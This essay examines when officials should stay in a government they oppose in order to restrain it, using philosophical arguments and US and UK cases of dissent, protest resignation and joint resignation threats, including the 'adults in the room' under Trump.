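# The moderating insider: when to stay in a government, or an AI company, in order to restrain it

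## What is a moderating insider, and what can one do?

When Donald Trump won the presidential election in November 2016, Erica Newland had been a lawyer for three months in the Office of Legal Counsel, the part of the US Department of Justice that reviews draft executive orders before a president issues them. She thought Trump was a bigot with no regard for democratic values, and she had to decide whether to stay in a government he would lead. In *A Practitioner’s Perspective on Complicity and Lesser Evils*, Newland (2021) recalls that she stayed because she dreaded who would replace her. In her first year under Trump she leaned toward the troubling assignments, which gave her the best chance to make a proposal "a little less cruel and a little more lawful". She also saw that her edits made the orders easier for judges to accept. She left a little more than two years after the election.

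A moderating insider is someone who, like Newland, stays in an institution whose conduct they oppose in order to make that conduct less bad. An official who agrees with the policy or stays only for the pension is not a moderating insider, though in practice motives are mixed. The usual defense of staying is the lesser-evil argument, that a person may take part in a wrong if refusing would lead to a worse one. Hannah Arendt, the political theorist who wrote about the collapse of public morality in Nazi Germany, rejected that argument outright.

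The legal philosopher David Luban (2021), in *Complicity and Lesser Evils*, calls such people "desk mitigators". He coined the phrase to match a German one, "desk perpetrator", for an official who sets wrongdoing in motion by drafting and signing papers. The same person is often both, because an official who softens an evil policy while carrying it out is still carrying it out. Luban also warns that the official's judgment may wear down until the abnormal looks normal to her, and that colleagues who see her at her desk may conclude that nothing very bad is going on. Newland noticed the first danger in herself. By 2018 she found it hard to tell which fights were worth having, and her cynicism was turning into numbness.

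### Seven courses of action

An official who objects to a policy has at least seven options, ordered roughly by how far each departs from ordinary service.

1. Obey. She carries out the policy and keeps her objection to herself.
2. Argue in private. She tells her superiors that the policy is wrong, or unlawful, or will not work. Newland did this constantly and occasionally yelled at the political appointees above her.
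3. Record formal dissent. She puts the objection in writing, through an official procedure if there is one, so that her superiors have to receive it and a record survives. More than 300 staff of the British Foreign Office did something close to this in May 2025, when they wrote to the foreign secretary, David Lammy, about possible British complicity in Israel's conduct in Gaza, according to the BBC's *Foreign Office staff told to consider resigning if they disagree over Gaza* (2025).
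4. Refuse a task. She stays in her post but declines a particular piece of work. The work then usually goes to the next desk, and whoever holds the draft is the one who can change it.
5. Obstruct covertly. She delays, leaks, or does the job badly on purpose. Rosemary O’Leary (2017), in *The New Guerrilla Government*, uses the phrase in her title for career officials who work against the wishes of their superiors. A milder version had a public defender in 2016: the legal commentator Benjamin Wittes, whom Newland read while making up her mind, thought it honorable to carry out destructive orders in a way that was "minimally effective, and thus minimally destructive".
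6. Leave quietly. She finds another job and gives no public reason.
7. Leave in protest. She resigns over the policy and says publicly why.

People's conduct does not always fit a single category. Newland left without a public statement, joined an organization that works against authoritarian drift in American government, and shortly afterwards wrote about her old office in *The Washington Post*. Moderating insiders most often say they are softening a policy, which usually involves both obeying and arguing.

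A threat to resign is also a mixture, since it combines an argument with the prospect of leaving. When the Reagan administration planned lie detector tests for every official with access to highly classified information, the secretary of state, George Shultz, told reporters that he would leave on the day his government told him it did not trust him. The White House quickly dropped the plan. Shultz had also objected, in August and again in December 1985, to selling arms to Iran in the hope of freeing American hostages, but he did not threaten to resign over the sales. He kept his distance while they went ahead, and a congressman later told him that he had "walked off the field when the score was against you". In Brown University's account of the two episodes, the political theorists Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson criticize him for threatening to resign over his personal honor but not over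 the more serious matter of the arms sales.

### Why "obey or resign" is too narrow

Many governments work with a much shorter list. The two most senior civil servants at the Foreign Office, Oliver Robbins and Nick Dyer, answered the May 16 Gaza letter on May 29 (Personnel Today, *Resign if you disagree with UK stance on Gaza, FCDO staff told*). According to The Independent, they told staff who disagreed profoundly that their "ultimate recourse" was to resign, and that this was "an honourable course". Scholars of public administration call the doctrine behind such replies the "ethic of neutrality". As Robert Roberts summarizes it in his work on principled dissent in the public service, career officials must carry out their orders, and if conscience forbids it they must quit.

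The case for the doctrine is serious. Voting for a government achieves little if unelected staff can quietly decide which of its policies take effect. A minister also needs advice from people who will not punish her for ignoring it. Both are strong reasons against covert obstruction, where an official keeps the authority of her post and hides how she is using it.

They apply much less to the other courses. An official who argues with her superiors, files a dissent, or openly declines a task leaves the decision with the people entitled to make it, who can overrule or dismiss her. Robbins and Dyer seem to have accepted this, since a recourse can only be "ultimate" if others come before it, and the Foreign Office pointed to its systems for raising concerns. The rule "obey or resign" also rests on a doubtful picture of administrative work. The political theory dissertation *Bureaucratic Discretion*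 points out that theorists have long idealized the official who simply carries out the sovereign's will, while researchers who study actual offices find that officials do not merely follow orders. An official who has to decide what a vague instruction means is already doing more than obeying. The rule has some force as a limit on sabotage, but it leaves out most of what a dissenting official can do.

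### Appointees, career officials and outside experts

How useful each course is depends on the kind of post.

The head of government chooses a political appointee such as Shultz and can dismiss him at any time. But the appointee is close to the decision and his departure is news, so his best tool is the threat to resign. Because the leader picked him, he can also be accused of disloyalty, a charge that career staff mostly escape. During the dispute over Iran, former high officials, some of them friends, called on Shultz to resign if he could not be loyal to the president.

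Career officials serve whichever government is in power and take longer to dismiss, but they are further from the decision. A contributor to the Illinois State Bar Association (2017) reminded colleagues that government lawyers rarely make the final choice of policy, even when they defend it in court, and may feel compelled to resign only in extreme instances. A career official's resignation seldom makes the newspapers. Rank does not always show how much influence an official has, though. Newland was junior and unknown, but by custom a president does not issue an executive order that her office has declined to approve, so she was editing drafts at a stage where they could still be stopped.

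An outside expert, such as a scientist on an advisory panel, earns her living elsewhere, so she loses little by leaving. Afterwards she can say what she likes, within the limits of any secrecy agreement. But formal dissent and covert obstruction are hardly options for her, because nobody needs her signature, she handles no files she could delay, and officials can stop asking for her advice if they tire of it.

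### Room to maneuver

Luban says these cases differ in *Spielraum*, or "room to maneuver", which is how far an insider can resist or alter policy before superiors remove or punish her. The German word refers to the tolerance in a machine, the small amount its parts can vary without jamming it. Luban learned this use of the word from Eduard Baumgarten, a philosopher who joined the Nazi Party to save his university career and later planned a memoir called *Spielraum unter Hitler*.

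Room to maneuver has to be judged post by post and issue by issue, because a milder government doesn't always allow more of it. Luban partly relies on the inference that if officials had room to do good even under Hitler, officials elsewhere should have more. But he immediately gives a counterexample. When the Reagan administration wanted to let religious universities discriminate by race and keep their tax exemption, a government tax lawyer whom Luban knows objected that this was illegal, and her superiors fired her at once. She had no room to maneuver on that issue, even though she worked in a democracy with courts and a free press.

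Newland's account illustrates such a judgment. The only person she knew to have been fired outright was Andrew McCabe, the deputy director of the FBI, who was far above her. She did not work on anything related to Russia, so the president was unlikely to attack her in a tweet. She was a white US citizen with no family to support and no pension at stake, and her credentials would get her another job. But she also considered her security clearance, because superiors can make life hard for an employee who holds one even when they cannot easily fire her. She concluded that her obscurity gave her more freedom than a prominent official had. Her superiors responded to the yelling by arguing back, which supported her conclusion.

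An official can have room to object without having influence. Shultz could object as forcefully as he liked to sending arms to Iran, in front of the president's other advisers, but the arms went anyway. That room also doesn't last. Newland left when she judged that she had used up her political capital, though by then she also suspected that she had used it too sparingly. In 2018 her office nominated her for the Attorney General's Distinguished Service Award, and receiving it with several colleagues made her think about how much room she had left unused. She proposes that anyone assessing an official who stayed should ask how much room the official left unused, and whether the official's presence gave the regime more room. Her own edits may have done that, if they led courts to let through orders that they would otherwise have stopped.

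### Results and blame

The discussion so far has judged staying by what it achieves. A separate question is what a person has to answer for even after making the best choice available. The standard case for distinguishing the two questions comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), which he wrote with J. J. C. Smart.

George has just finished a doctorate in chemistry and cannot find work. His health is poor, his wife has to support the family, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist can get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological warfare. George says he cannot accept because he opposes such research. The older man replies that the laboratory will carry on regardless, and that the job will certainly go to a contemporary of George's who has no scruples and would probably pursue the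 research with more zeal. He is offering George the job partly because that zeal alarms him.

A utilitarian, for whom the right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall, thinks George should obviously take the job, because his family will be better off and the weapons will be developed more slowly. This answer relies on a doctrine that Williams calls negative responsibility. It holds that if George knows refusing will lead to a worse outcome than accepting, then by refusing he becomes as responsible for that outcome as for anything he does himself, even if another man's zeal brings it about.

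Williams thinks it makes a great deal of difference. He holds that each of us is specially responsible for what we ourselves do, and opposition to these weapons may be one of the commitments George has built his life around. The utilitarian tells him to set that commitment aside because, given a rival's ambitions, doing so happens to produce the better outcome. Williams calls this an attack on George's integrity, by which he means that a person's actions come from his own convictions, and he concludes that the utilitarian answer is wrong in George's case.

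One can accept the separation without accepting that conclusion. Suppose George takes the job and works slowly. The result is better than if he had refused, but he spends his days developing weapons that he believes no one should develop. If he refuses, the rival is the one who does the extra work. Ranking the outcomes does not settle what each man is responsible for. A consistent utilitarian thinks it does. On that view, if taking the job was best, George did nothing wrong, and any guilt he feels is irrational and should count for little or nothing.

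The utilitarian's sharper reply is that refusing is self-indulgent, because George would keep his conscience clear while other people suffer the consequences. Jonathan Glover called this a possessive attitude toward one's own virtue. Newland used a version of this argument on herself when she decided to stay, reasoning that the people whose lives her work affected did not care whether her hands were clean.

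Williams answered this charge twice. In 1973 he discussed a harder example, in which a traveler named Jim can save nineteen captives by shooting a twentieth. Williams thought the utilitarian was probably right about this case, but he argued that calling Jim squeamish gives him no new reason to shoot. It encourages him to regard his revulsion as merely an unpleasant feeling, when he takes it as a sign that the act is wrong, and whether he is right about that is the point in dispute. In a later essay, *Utilitarianism and moral self-indulgence* (1981), Williams argued that the charge of self-indulgence, if it is more than abuse, is that someone is motivated by concern for their own generosity or purity instead of for the people or things at stake. Some people who refuse do have that motive. Someone who says "not through me" may fear contamination, but may also simply object to the act and be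 aware of objecting. A utilitarian can be self-indulgent too, if he treasures the image of himself as the one who cares about everybody.

This means the charge cannot be made against everyone who refuses or resigns. Moderating insiders are open to the same suspicion, since an official can become fond of the idea that she is the only source of restraint. But this does not show that refusing is right. Even if George's motives are spotless, the rival's weapons may still arrive sooner if he refuses.

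An official's position differs from George's in important ways. Williams stipulated that George knows what will happen if he refuses, whereas Newland could only guess who would replace her. An official already in post also has a range of options between obeying and leaving, while George can only say yes or no. Williams himself warned against treating political cases as larger versions of private ones, because people trust someone in public office to get results, and she may have to do distasteful things to get them. George has not yet promised anyone anything, but Newland had taken an oath, which she read as requiring her to oppose manifestly unlawful actions. She regarded this duty as a reason to stay for two years, and eventually as a reason to leave.

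## What has resigning in protest achieved in American and British government?

Newland made no public statement when she left, so her departure put little pressure on anyone. An official who resigns in protest gives up whatever influence the post carried, hoping that a public explanation will stop the policy or make it harder to pursue. Whether that trade is worthwhile depends heavily on the constitution, because a British minister who resigns still has a seat in Parliament, while an American cabinet secretary who resigns usually has no public position.

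### What an official keeps after leaving

The British doctrine of collective responsibility requires ministers to defend cabinet decisions in public or resign. It forces out people who might have complained but stayed in another system, but it also makes resignation familiar and gives it a set procedure. The former minister returns to being an ordinary member of the House of Commons and can explain the decision in a personal statement, which other members by custom hear without interrupting. Those members can defeat the government's bills, and the prime minister's own party can replace its leader.

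The US Constitution bars members of Congress from holding executive office, so a secretary of state who resigns has no seat in Congress to return to. The president serves a fixed term and does not need the cabinet's support to finish it. Future employment also matters. Drawing on her career as a British diplomat, including two years on loan to the State and Defense Departments, Hall Hall (2021) points out in *Should I Stay or Should I Go?* that political appointees are extremely rare in British ministries but hold thousands of senior posts in Washington. Someone who hopes for another such post needs a future president to appoint her.

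Career officials in both countries have no seat in the legislature. In Britain, the Official Secrets Act also binds them after they leave. Carne Ross, who had been Britain's Iraq expert at the United Nations, resigned in 2004 over the case for war. The Foreign Office's security department wrote to warn him that it would have him prosecuted if he said anything publicly about his work, and the ministry's personnel department offered him psychiatric counselling.

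### Why Americans usually leave quietly

Edward Weisband, a political scientist, and Thomas Franck, an international lawyer, wrote the standard study of resignations in American government, *Resignation in Protest* (1975). They examined a little under 400 resignations from senior federal posts between 1900 and 1970, and found that fewer than one in ten of the officials protested in public. Only 3 percent of the protesters, or one person, ever returned to a post as high as the one they had left.

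Many of the silent majority had nothing to protest about, so the figures do not show that nine in ten officials kept their objections to themselves. Motives are also hard to classify. When Charles Frankel resigned as an assistant secretary of state in 1967, he wrote in his letter only that he wanted to return to private life. According to the newspaper report *Official Resigns in Dismay*, his associates told reporters that he was dismayed over Vietnam but had been even more disappointed by Congress's refusal to pay for cultural attachés.

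Weisband and Franck explained the silence by what they called "team play". American political culture treats an official who goes public as disloyal to the president, and the people who hand out jobs remember it. *Muslim Ban or Otherwise* (Davis, 2017) quotes their conclusion that "ostracism, rather than respectability, is the probable reward for ethical autonomy." They thought Britain did better, and British careers support their view. Time's *The Beginning of the End?* reported that Aneurin Bevan resigned from Clement Attlee's Labour cabinet over its budget in 1951 and that Harold Wilson followed the next day. Wilson became prime minister in 1964.

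Their remedy was for the public to make dissent easier by treating dissenters with respect. Davis, a law professor writing just after Trump first took office, draws a more cautious lesson from the same record. Since the culture punishes protest resignations, he thinks officials should argue passionately inside, then either resign with a bland excuse or wait to be fired. His example of waiting to be fired is Sally Yates, the acting attorney general, who circulated a memo against Trump's travel ban in January 2017 and lost her job for it. Because she wrote the memo while in office, it remained an official act of the department, which a resignation letter would not have been.

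### British ministers

Anthony Eden resigned as foreign secretary in February 1938 over a disagreement with Prime Minister Neville Chamberlain about relations with Mussolini's Italy. *Anthony Eden Resigns*, the script of a newsreel from that week, describes crowds cheering him in Downing Street and both men giving their reasons in Parliament. Chamberlain replaced him with Lord Halifax, the expected successor from the start, signed an agreement with Italy in April and went to Munich in September to settle with Hitler. Eden did not lead a revolt against him. The resignation greatly improved Eden's reputation, and he was back in government when war broke out, but it is hard to find any effect on the policy he had objected to.

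Geoffrey Howe's resignation is the best British evidence that resigning in protest can have a large effect. Howe was deputy prime minister and had served under Margaret Thatcher for eleven years when he resigned on November 1, 1990, over her hostility to closer European integration. On November 13 he told the Commons that she was undermining her own ministers and invited others to consider their response. Michael Heseltine, who had walked out of her cabinet in 1986, announced the next day that he would challenge her for the party leadership. On November 20 she beat him by 204 votes to 152, four votes short of the margin she needed to win outright, and two days later she announced that she would resign.

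The timing makes it very likely that Howe's speech brought on the leadership contest. But Thatcher's government was already in trouble over the poll tax, a deeply unpopular local tax, Heseltine had been waiting for years, and the party was nearly ready for a contest. Howe had more effect on who led the party than on its European policy. Thatcher's successor, John Major, negotiated more warmly but still kept Britain out of the single currency.

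In 2003 two British ministers opposed invading Iraq without United Nations authority, but only one resigned before the Commons voted on the war. Robin Cook, a former foreign secretary, resigned on March 17, and his speech that evening drew applause, which Commons custom forbids. The next day 139 Labour members supported an amendment against the war, but the Conservative opposition sided with the government and the Commons approved the invasion by 412 votes to 149. Clare Short, the international development secretary, had said in a radio interview on March 9 that she would resign if Britain fought without UN authority. She stayed because she was persuaded that she could help secure a UN role in rebuilding Iraq, then resigned on May 12, saying that Tony Blair had broken his promises to her about that role.

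Neither Cook nor Short stopped the invasion of Iraq. Short stayed for the reasons a moderating insider would give, but by her own account she did not get what she stayed for. She also lost credibility, because she had publicly threatened to resign and then stayed. Cook, by contrast, said in his speech before the invasion that Iraq probably had no usable weapons of mass destruction, and later inquiries supported that judgment.

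In more recent cases too, a minister's resignation has mattered when members of Parliament were ready to vote against the government. Anneliese Dodds resigned as development minister in February 2025 over a cut to overseas aid, but no large revolt followed and the cut went ahead. Vicky Foxcroft resigned as a government whip that June over cuts to disability benefits, and within two weeks ministers had dropped the main cuts. More than 120 Labour members had signed an amendment that would have killed the bill, so her resignation probably contributed little to the retreat. Most ministers who resign do not do so in protest. Eleven of Keir Starmer's ministers had resigned by the time of the Institute for Government's *Ministers resigning from government*, which counts resignations for any reason. The most prominent, Angela Rayner, left after underpaying tax on a flat.

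### American cabinet officers

On October 20, 1973, Richard Nixon ordered his attorney general, Elliot Richardson, to fire Archibald Cox, the special prosecutor who was demanding the White House tapes in the Watergate investigation. Richardson had promised the Senate that he would protect Cox's independence, so he refused and resigned. His deputy, William Ruckelshaus, also refused and left the same evening. The Intercept (2017) reports that Nixon dismissed Ruckelshaus, while *Should We Stay or Should We Go* (Clark, 2021) lists him as resigning. Robert Bork, the Justice Department's third-ranking official, then fired Cox.

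The two departures did not save Cox, but Nixon could not present the firing as routine after two senior Republicans had given up their posts rather than carry it out. Within days, the public reaction pushed him to hand over some of the tapes and the House to look at impeachment. By November 1 there was a new special prosecutor, Leon Jaworski, who took the case to the Supreme Court and won. Nixon resigned the following August.

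Bork had planned to fire Cox and then resign, but Richardson and Ruckelshaus urged him to stay, because the department had no clear line of succession after him and they feared it would fall apart. Cox's staff kept their jobs under the new prosecutor, and Bork later claimed some credit for that. But he had carried out the order the others had refused, and a federal judge ruled in November that the firing was illegal. If he had refused too, Nixon would have had to look for someone else to fire Cox, and nobody knows whom he would have found or what would have happened to the investigation in the meantime.

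Cyrus Vance's resignation achieved much less. Jacoby, a newspaper columnist, lists him among the occasional American officials who resign on principle. As secretary of state, Vance opposed Jimmy Carter's plan to rescue the hostages in Iran by force in April 1980. He told Carter beforehand that he would resign whether or not the raid worked, and kept this secret until it was over. The secrecy protected the soldiers, but it also prevented his resignation from putting public pressure on the decision. The raid failed in the desert and eight servicemen died. Vance's judgment looked sound afterwards, but Carter replaced him and carried on.

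### Officials whom nobody has heard of

Four State Department officials resigned over American policy in the Bosnian war, though Jacoby counts five such resignations between 1992 and 1994. George Kenney, the acting head of the Yugoslavia desk, resigned in 1992, and his public exit shocked Washington, according to The Intercept. Marshall Harris, Jon Western and Stephen Walker followed within three weeks of each other in August 1993. They believed that Bosnian Serb forces were committing genocide against Bosnia's Muslims and that the United States had gone from tolerating it to assisting it.

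Disagreement alone did not lead Stephen Walker to resign, according to a later account in the *Foreign Service Journal* by Steve Walker, an unrelated diplomat. In April 1993, twelve officers sent the secretary of state, Warren Christopher, a formal dissent. He met them but changed nothing. Superiors who suspected Stephen Walker's group of leaking then shut it out of policy discussions. On Friday, August 20, a senior official told him that the United States would privately press the Bosnian Muslims to accept a partition plan drafted by the Serbian president, Slobodan Milosevic. Stephen Walker submitted his resignation letter on Monday.

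The policy he objected to lasted about two more years. NATO began sustained bombing of Bosnian Serb forces in late August 1995, after those forces had murdered some 8,000 men and boys at Srebrenica. The resignations may have helped critics in Congress and the press by showing that officials who read the diplomatic cables agreed with them. But the massacre and the changing military balance explain the 1995 change in policy well enough without the resignations.

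Eric Rubin, who signed the 1993 dissent and stayed in the service, told Hall Hall that resignations rarely affect policy. He calls people who resign in protest "One Day Wonders", who get a few days of news coverage and perhaps an invitation to write an article. He cites Iraq as proof. Three US diplomats, including Ann Wright, the deputy head of the American embassy in Mongolia, resigned publicly over the invasion, which went ahead on schedule.

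Hall Hall herself decided to resign even though she doubted that it would work. From 2018 she was the British embassy's Brexit counselor in Washington, explaining to Americans how Britain would leave the European Union. She did not support Brexit, but voters had chosen it lawfully, and for a year she felt no conflict. That changed after Boris Johnson became prime minister in July 2019. She thought the official talking points now went beyond presenting Brexit favorably and misled people, especially about its consequences for peace in Northern Ireland.

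She first tried to change the talking points from within. She asked London for corrections and got a few. In September she filed a formal complaint that particular lines broke the civil service code, and a few weeks later she learned that a career official, not a political adviser, would now have the final say over the talking points. The written versions improved somewhat, but Johnson and his ministers kept using the old lines, and American audiences asked her why the prime minister was saying something different.

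Fifteen years earlier, as head of human rights at the Foreign Office, she had been unhappy with the government's evasions about torture but had never thought of resigning. This was partly because she could still believe the argument was open, and partly because her work also covered other things. In 2019 her entire job was Brexit, and it required her to say in public what she believed to be untrue. She had told her superiors that she would leave if Johnson defied an act of Parliament requiring him to seek a delay. He complied at the last moment, but she left anyway because by then the work was damaging her health. She also notes that she was in a position to leave because she was married to an American, held a green card and had already been an ambassador.

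She resigned on December 3, nine days before a general election, because she wanted any effect to come before people voted. The Foreign Office urgently asked her not to publicize it, and she agreed. Someone leaked her letter to CNN, the story ran for a few days while she refused interviews, and Johnson won the election. She says the formal complaint she made while still in her job changed a government procedure, but she could not identify anything that her resignation changed.

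### Leaving together, or threatening to

The largest collection of American cases comes from Clark, a law professor, who found more than a hundred "principled resignations" in Trump's first term. She counted any resignation with some indication that the official disagreed with an act of the administration or a statement by Trump. She worked from published lists of departures, news coverage and social media. Fifty-five of those who resigned worked full-time: 21 civil servants, 7 Obama appointees and 27 Trump appointees. The other 87 were part-timers, mostly members of advisory boards, and Obama or his appointees had chosen 59 of them.

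That breakdown makes the total less striking. About six in ten of these people gave up only a part-time role, and most of those part-timers had joined before Trump took office. Twenty-three of the Trump appointees left only after the attack on the Capitol on January 6, 2021, with two weeks of the term remaining. Clark thinks the total was much higher than under earlier presidents, but she says she knows of no comparable list for any of them.

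Many of those who resigned did so in groups, often with little effect on policy. Six members of the presidential council on HIV/AIDS resigned together in June 2017, and six months later Trump dismissed the rest. Clark finds that a joint threat to resign by senior people is much more powerful. In March 2004 the leaders of the Justice Department were ready to resign if George W. Bush renewed a secret surveillance program that they had concluded was illegal, and he changed the program. In January 2021 Trump planned to replace the acting attorney general, Jeffrey Rosen, with a more compliant lawyer who would use the department to help overturn the election. The department's political appointees threatened to resign together, and Trump backed down.

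A joint threat to resign avoids the main weaknesses of a resignation. Officials make it before the decision, while the leader can still change course, and they keep their posts if it works. They are also harder to replace as a group. A president who loses one assistant attorney general can promote another, but losing the whole leadership in a night would leave the department unable to function and lead to news coverage he could not control. In June 1989, Howe and the chancellor, Nigel Lawson, similarly told Thatcher that they would both resign unless she set out terms for joining the European exchange rate system. She did, and a month later she moved Howe out of the Foreign Office.

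There is also better evidence that these threats had an effect than there is for most resignations. Witnesses to the January 2021 meeting later told Congress that they had warned Trump of mass resignations before he dropped the plan. His White House lawyers also opposed it, so the threat was not the only pressure on him. Bush, who gave way in 2004, wrote in his memoir, *Decision Points* (2010), that he thought of Richardson and Ruckelshaus and did not want to repeat that crisis. If so, their resignations in 1973 had a further effect thirty years later, by making other people's threats to resign believable.

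Such threats are hard to organize. Miles Taylor, a senior homeland security official under Trump, told Hall Hall that he spent six months trying to arrange a joint resignation by cabinet-level officials, but that they all backed out. The Justice Department leaders had an easier task because they worked in one building and faced a single order that they all thought unlawful.

### Resignations since 2025

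In February 2025 Emil Bove, the acting deputy attorney general, ordered federal prosecutors in Manhattan to drop the corruption case against New York's mayor, Eric Adams. Danielle Sassoon, the interim US attorney there, resigned rather than comply. At least six other prosecutors followed within days, including the lead prosecutor on the case, according to CREW's *Public servants with nearly 450 years of experience have resigned in protest*. Three more left later when the department wanted them to admit that refusing the order had been wrong.

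The department eventually found a lawyer to sign the motion. But Sassoon's letter had publicly explained why she thought the dismissal was a trade for the mayor's help with immigration enforcement, which Adams denied, and the judge, Dale Ho, examined the request closely. The government had asked to keep the option of reviving the charges, which would have given it leverage over the mayor. In April, Ho dismissed the case permanently. The prosecutors failed to save the prosecution, but their account probably helped deprive the government of that leverage. This result depended on a judge who had to rule on the motion and could read what they had written.

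CREW, an advocacy group critical of the administration, counted 72 public protest resignations in the first eight months of Trump's second term, according to Raw Story's *'Without precedent'*. Twenty-one technologists left the former US Digital Service together on February 25. Two acting heads of the tax agency resigned after refusing to give immigration officers taxpayers' data, and in April the administration signed an agreement to share such data. Nearly all the members of the Fulbright scholarship board resigned on June 11 over interference with its awards, according to the Revolving Door Project. In August, several leaders of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention resigned over the firing of their director, Susan Monarez, who did not get her job back, Common Dreams reported. CREW and Clark used different definitions, so their totals do not show how much protest resignations increased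 between Trump's two terms.

### Judging the effect

Most officials who resigned in protest had already lost the argument. When a threat to resign works, as Shultz's did over lie detector tests, the official stays, and a private threat may leave no record. The visible cases therefore make the willingness to resign look less effective than it is. The famous successes exaggerate the effect of resigning, because Nixon and Thatcher were both vulnerable before anyone resigned, and people remember the resignations that came just before a leader's fall.

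Even when a result closely follows a resignation, it can be hard to tell whether the resignation caused it. Nora Dannehy was the senior aide to John Durham, the prosecutor whom Attorney General William Barr had asked to investigate the origins of the FBI's Russia inquiry. She resigned without explanation in 2020, while Barr was pressing for a report before the election. Abramson (2021), in *Political Resignations*, says that her silent exit worked to prevent Barr from using the investigation politically. No report appeared before the election, which is consistent with Abramson's claim but also with Durham simply not being ready.

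Judging a resignation requires comparing it with what the official could have done by staying, which is usually a guess. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser reported that when cabinet secretaries Betsy DeVos and Elaine Chao resigned after the Capitol attack, critics complained that they had given up their chance to join an attempt to remove Trump under the 25th Amendment. The amendment lets the vice president and a majority of the cabinet declare a president unable to serve. But there is no sign that the vice president would have agreed, so the two secretaries may have given up little real power.

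Resigning in protest can harm the people who stay. Feaver (2017), in *Resign in Protest?*, argues that advocates of protest resignation exaggerate its benefits and understate its harms. He is writing about military officers, who he thinks can already give advice within the chain of command and would provoke a crisis with civilian leaders if they resigned to publicize a disagreement. A milder version of this worry applies to civilians, because a leader who expects subordinates to resign may confide in fewer of them or choose them for loyalty, though nobody has measured how often that happens.

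Kurt Volker, who resigned as Trump's envoy for Ukraine in 2019, told Hall Hall that the only reason to resign is that one cannot in good conscience continue, and that elected leaders are entitled to ignore a resignation. He thinks resignations should not be judged by their effect. Ross resigned for reasons of conscience and says he regrets the timing but not the decision. He had drafted several resignation letters earlier, while he was still in New York, but had been too frightened to send them.

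## Did the "adults in the room" restrain Trump, and were they entitled to?

In the weeks after the November 2016 election, Newland and her colleagues decided whether to stay, while lawyers and foreign policy experts argued publicly about what people like them should do. The case for serving rested on a prediction that sensible people near Trump could restrain him. His first term tested that prediction, and journalists came to call the officials expected to restrain him "the adults in the room".

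### The argument over serving

The columnist Ross Douthat wrote in *The New York Times* that responsible people had a duty to accept posts. In Clark's summary, Douthat saw fear of how Trump might govern as the reason to serve, because experienced appointees would reduce the danger and sycophants would increase it.

Hennessey (2016), in *The Duty To Serve in Trump's America?*, came to the same view overnight. She had been a lawyer at the National Security Agency, which intercepts foreign communications, and before the election she had agreed that political appointees should stay away from Trump. She changed her mind because she thought the character of the people in charge is often what separates legitimate surveillance from the harassment of citizens. Her safeguard was a resignation letter, written on the first day and kept in a desk drawer until someone asked for something unlawful or harmful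 to the country.

Luban argued the other side on the legal website Just Security five days later, though his advice was conditional. If Trump meant to build an authoritarian presidency that went after its opponents, nobody should join, and those already inside should leave if they could do so without ruining themselves. If he did not, Luban found the case for serving "compelling", although officials would still have to refuse any part in torture or mass roundups. Following Arendt, he held that people who take part in a government support it, whatever they privately think. One objection is that someone else will take the job, so one person's refusal changes nothing. Luban answered that in the authoritarian case the insider changes nothing either, and deludes herself if she thinks she can even slow things down.

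Wittes (2016), in *Reflections on Service in a Trump Administration*, thought career lawyers should stay, partly because resigning over a specific illegal order has more force than resigning over the political atmosphere. He thought people should generally decline political appointments, since accepting one is "an act of affiliation" with the president. He allowed exceptions only for people who had enough public standing to push back and were ready to resign publicly within three months. If Trump had promised something illegal or repugnant in their area, they also needed a commitment that their department would not have to do it. Wittes suggested that James Mattis, a retired Marine general, and Mitt Romney might have the standing.

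Eliot Cohen, counselor to the State Department under George W. Bush, had opposed Trump from the start. On November 10 he encouraged conservatives to serve, according to War on the Rocks. Five days later he retracted this in *The Washington Post*. A friend had asked him to suggest people for the new administration, and their emails had turned ugly. Salon (2016) reports that Cohen had made up with the friend and blamed the emails on "a momentary eruption of temper", but still called them a tipping point. He later told the Carnegie Council that people should stay clear of the White House, but would not say the same of the Defense Department. In January 2017 he warned friends who were still tempted to serve that the Devil "prefers to collect his purchase on the installment plan" (Drollette, 2017).

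Much of this disagreement was about facts that nobody knew yet. Douthat admitted that his argument would weaken if Trump filled the top posts with sycophants, and Luban's advice depended entirely on Trump's intentions. Oona Hathaway, a law professor who answered yes in Just Security's *Work for the Trump Administration?*, warned that she would have to change her answer if the leaders Trump chose were vile enough. Cohen changed his answer because of a quarrel with one friend.

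### What the senior officials did

Several of Trump's first appointees had the kind of standing Wittes had in mind. Mattis became secretary of defense, the first former general in the post since George Marshall in 1950, according to Foreign Affairs' *The Dilemma of Duty Under Trump*. John Kelly, another retired Marine general, ran the Department of Homeland Security and then became White House chief of staff. H. R. McMaster, a serving Army general, was Trump's second national security adviser. Gary Cohn, a former president of Goldman Sachs, directed economic policy from the White House.

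The best evidence of restraint concerns a less famous official, White House counsel Don McGahn. Robert Mueller, the special counsel, was investigating Russian interference in the 2016 election and Trump's conduct. In June 2017 Trump called McGahn at home and told him to have Mueller removed. McGahn decided he would rather resign and did not pass on the order, and Mueller stayed. Trump denies giving the order, but Mueller's 2019 report relies on interviews in which lying would have been a crime. Mueller concluded that Trump's attempts to influence the investigation had mostly failed because people around him declined to carry out his orders.

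The most famous story is weaker evidence. Bob Woodward's *Fear* (2018) opens with Cohn removing a draft letter from the president's desk in September 2017. The letter would have withdrawn the United States from its trade agreement with South Korea, and Cohn feared this would damage an alliance that helps detect North Korean missiles. Woodward reproduces the letter, but his account of its removal relies on unnamed sources. Cohn said the book did not accurately portray his experience. Rob Porter, the aide who managed the president's papers, said that talk of stealing documents misunderstood how the White House reviewed them. Trump never withdrew, and signed a revised agreement a year later. Other advisers had argued openly for staying in the agreement, so even if Cohn did take the letter, it is hard to know how much difference that made.

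Woodward also reports that Trump wanted to kill Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, after a chemical attack in April 2017, and that Mattis told an aide they would do nothing of the kind. Mattis prepared options for a limited strike on a Syrian air base, and Trump chose from them. Trump at first denied that anyone had discussed killing Assad, but in 2020 he said on television that he would have preferred to do it and that Mattis had been against it. His account confirms the disagreement, but not Mattis's remark to his aide.

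McMaster's main success came through ordinary argument. In August 2017 Trump announced that he would send more troops to Afghanistan, as McMaster had urged. Trump said in the speech that his original instinct had been to pull out, which is good evidence that advisers changed his mind. It is unclear whether this was moderation, since Trump had wanted to end a long war and instead enlarged it.

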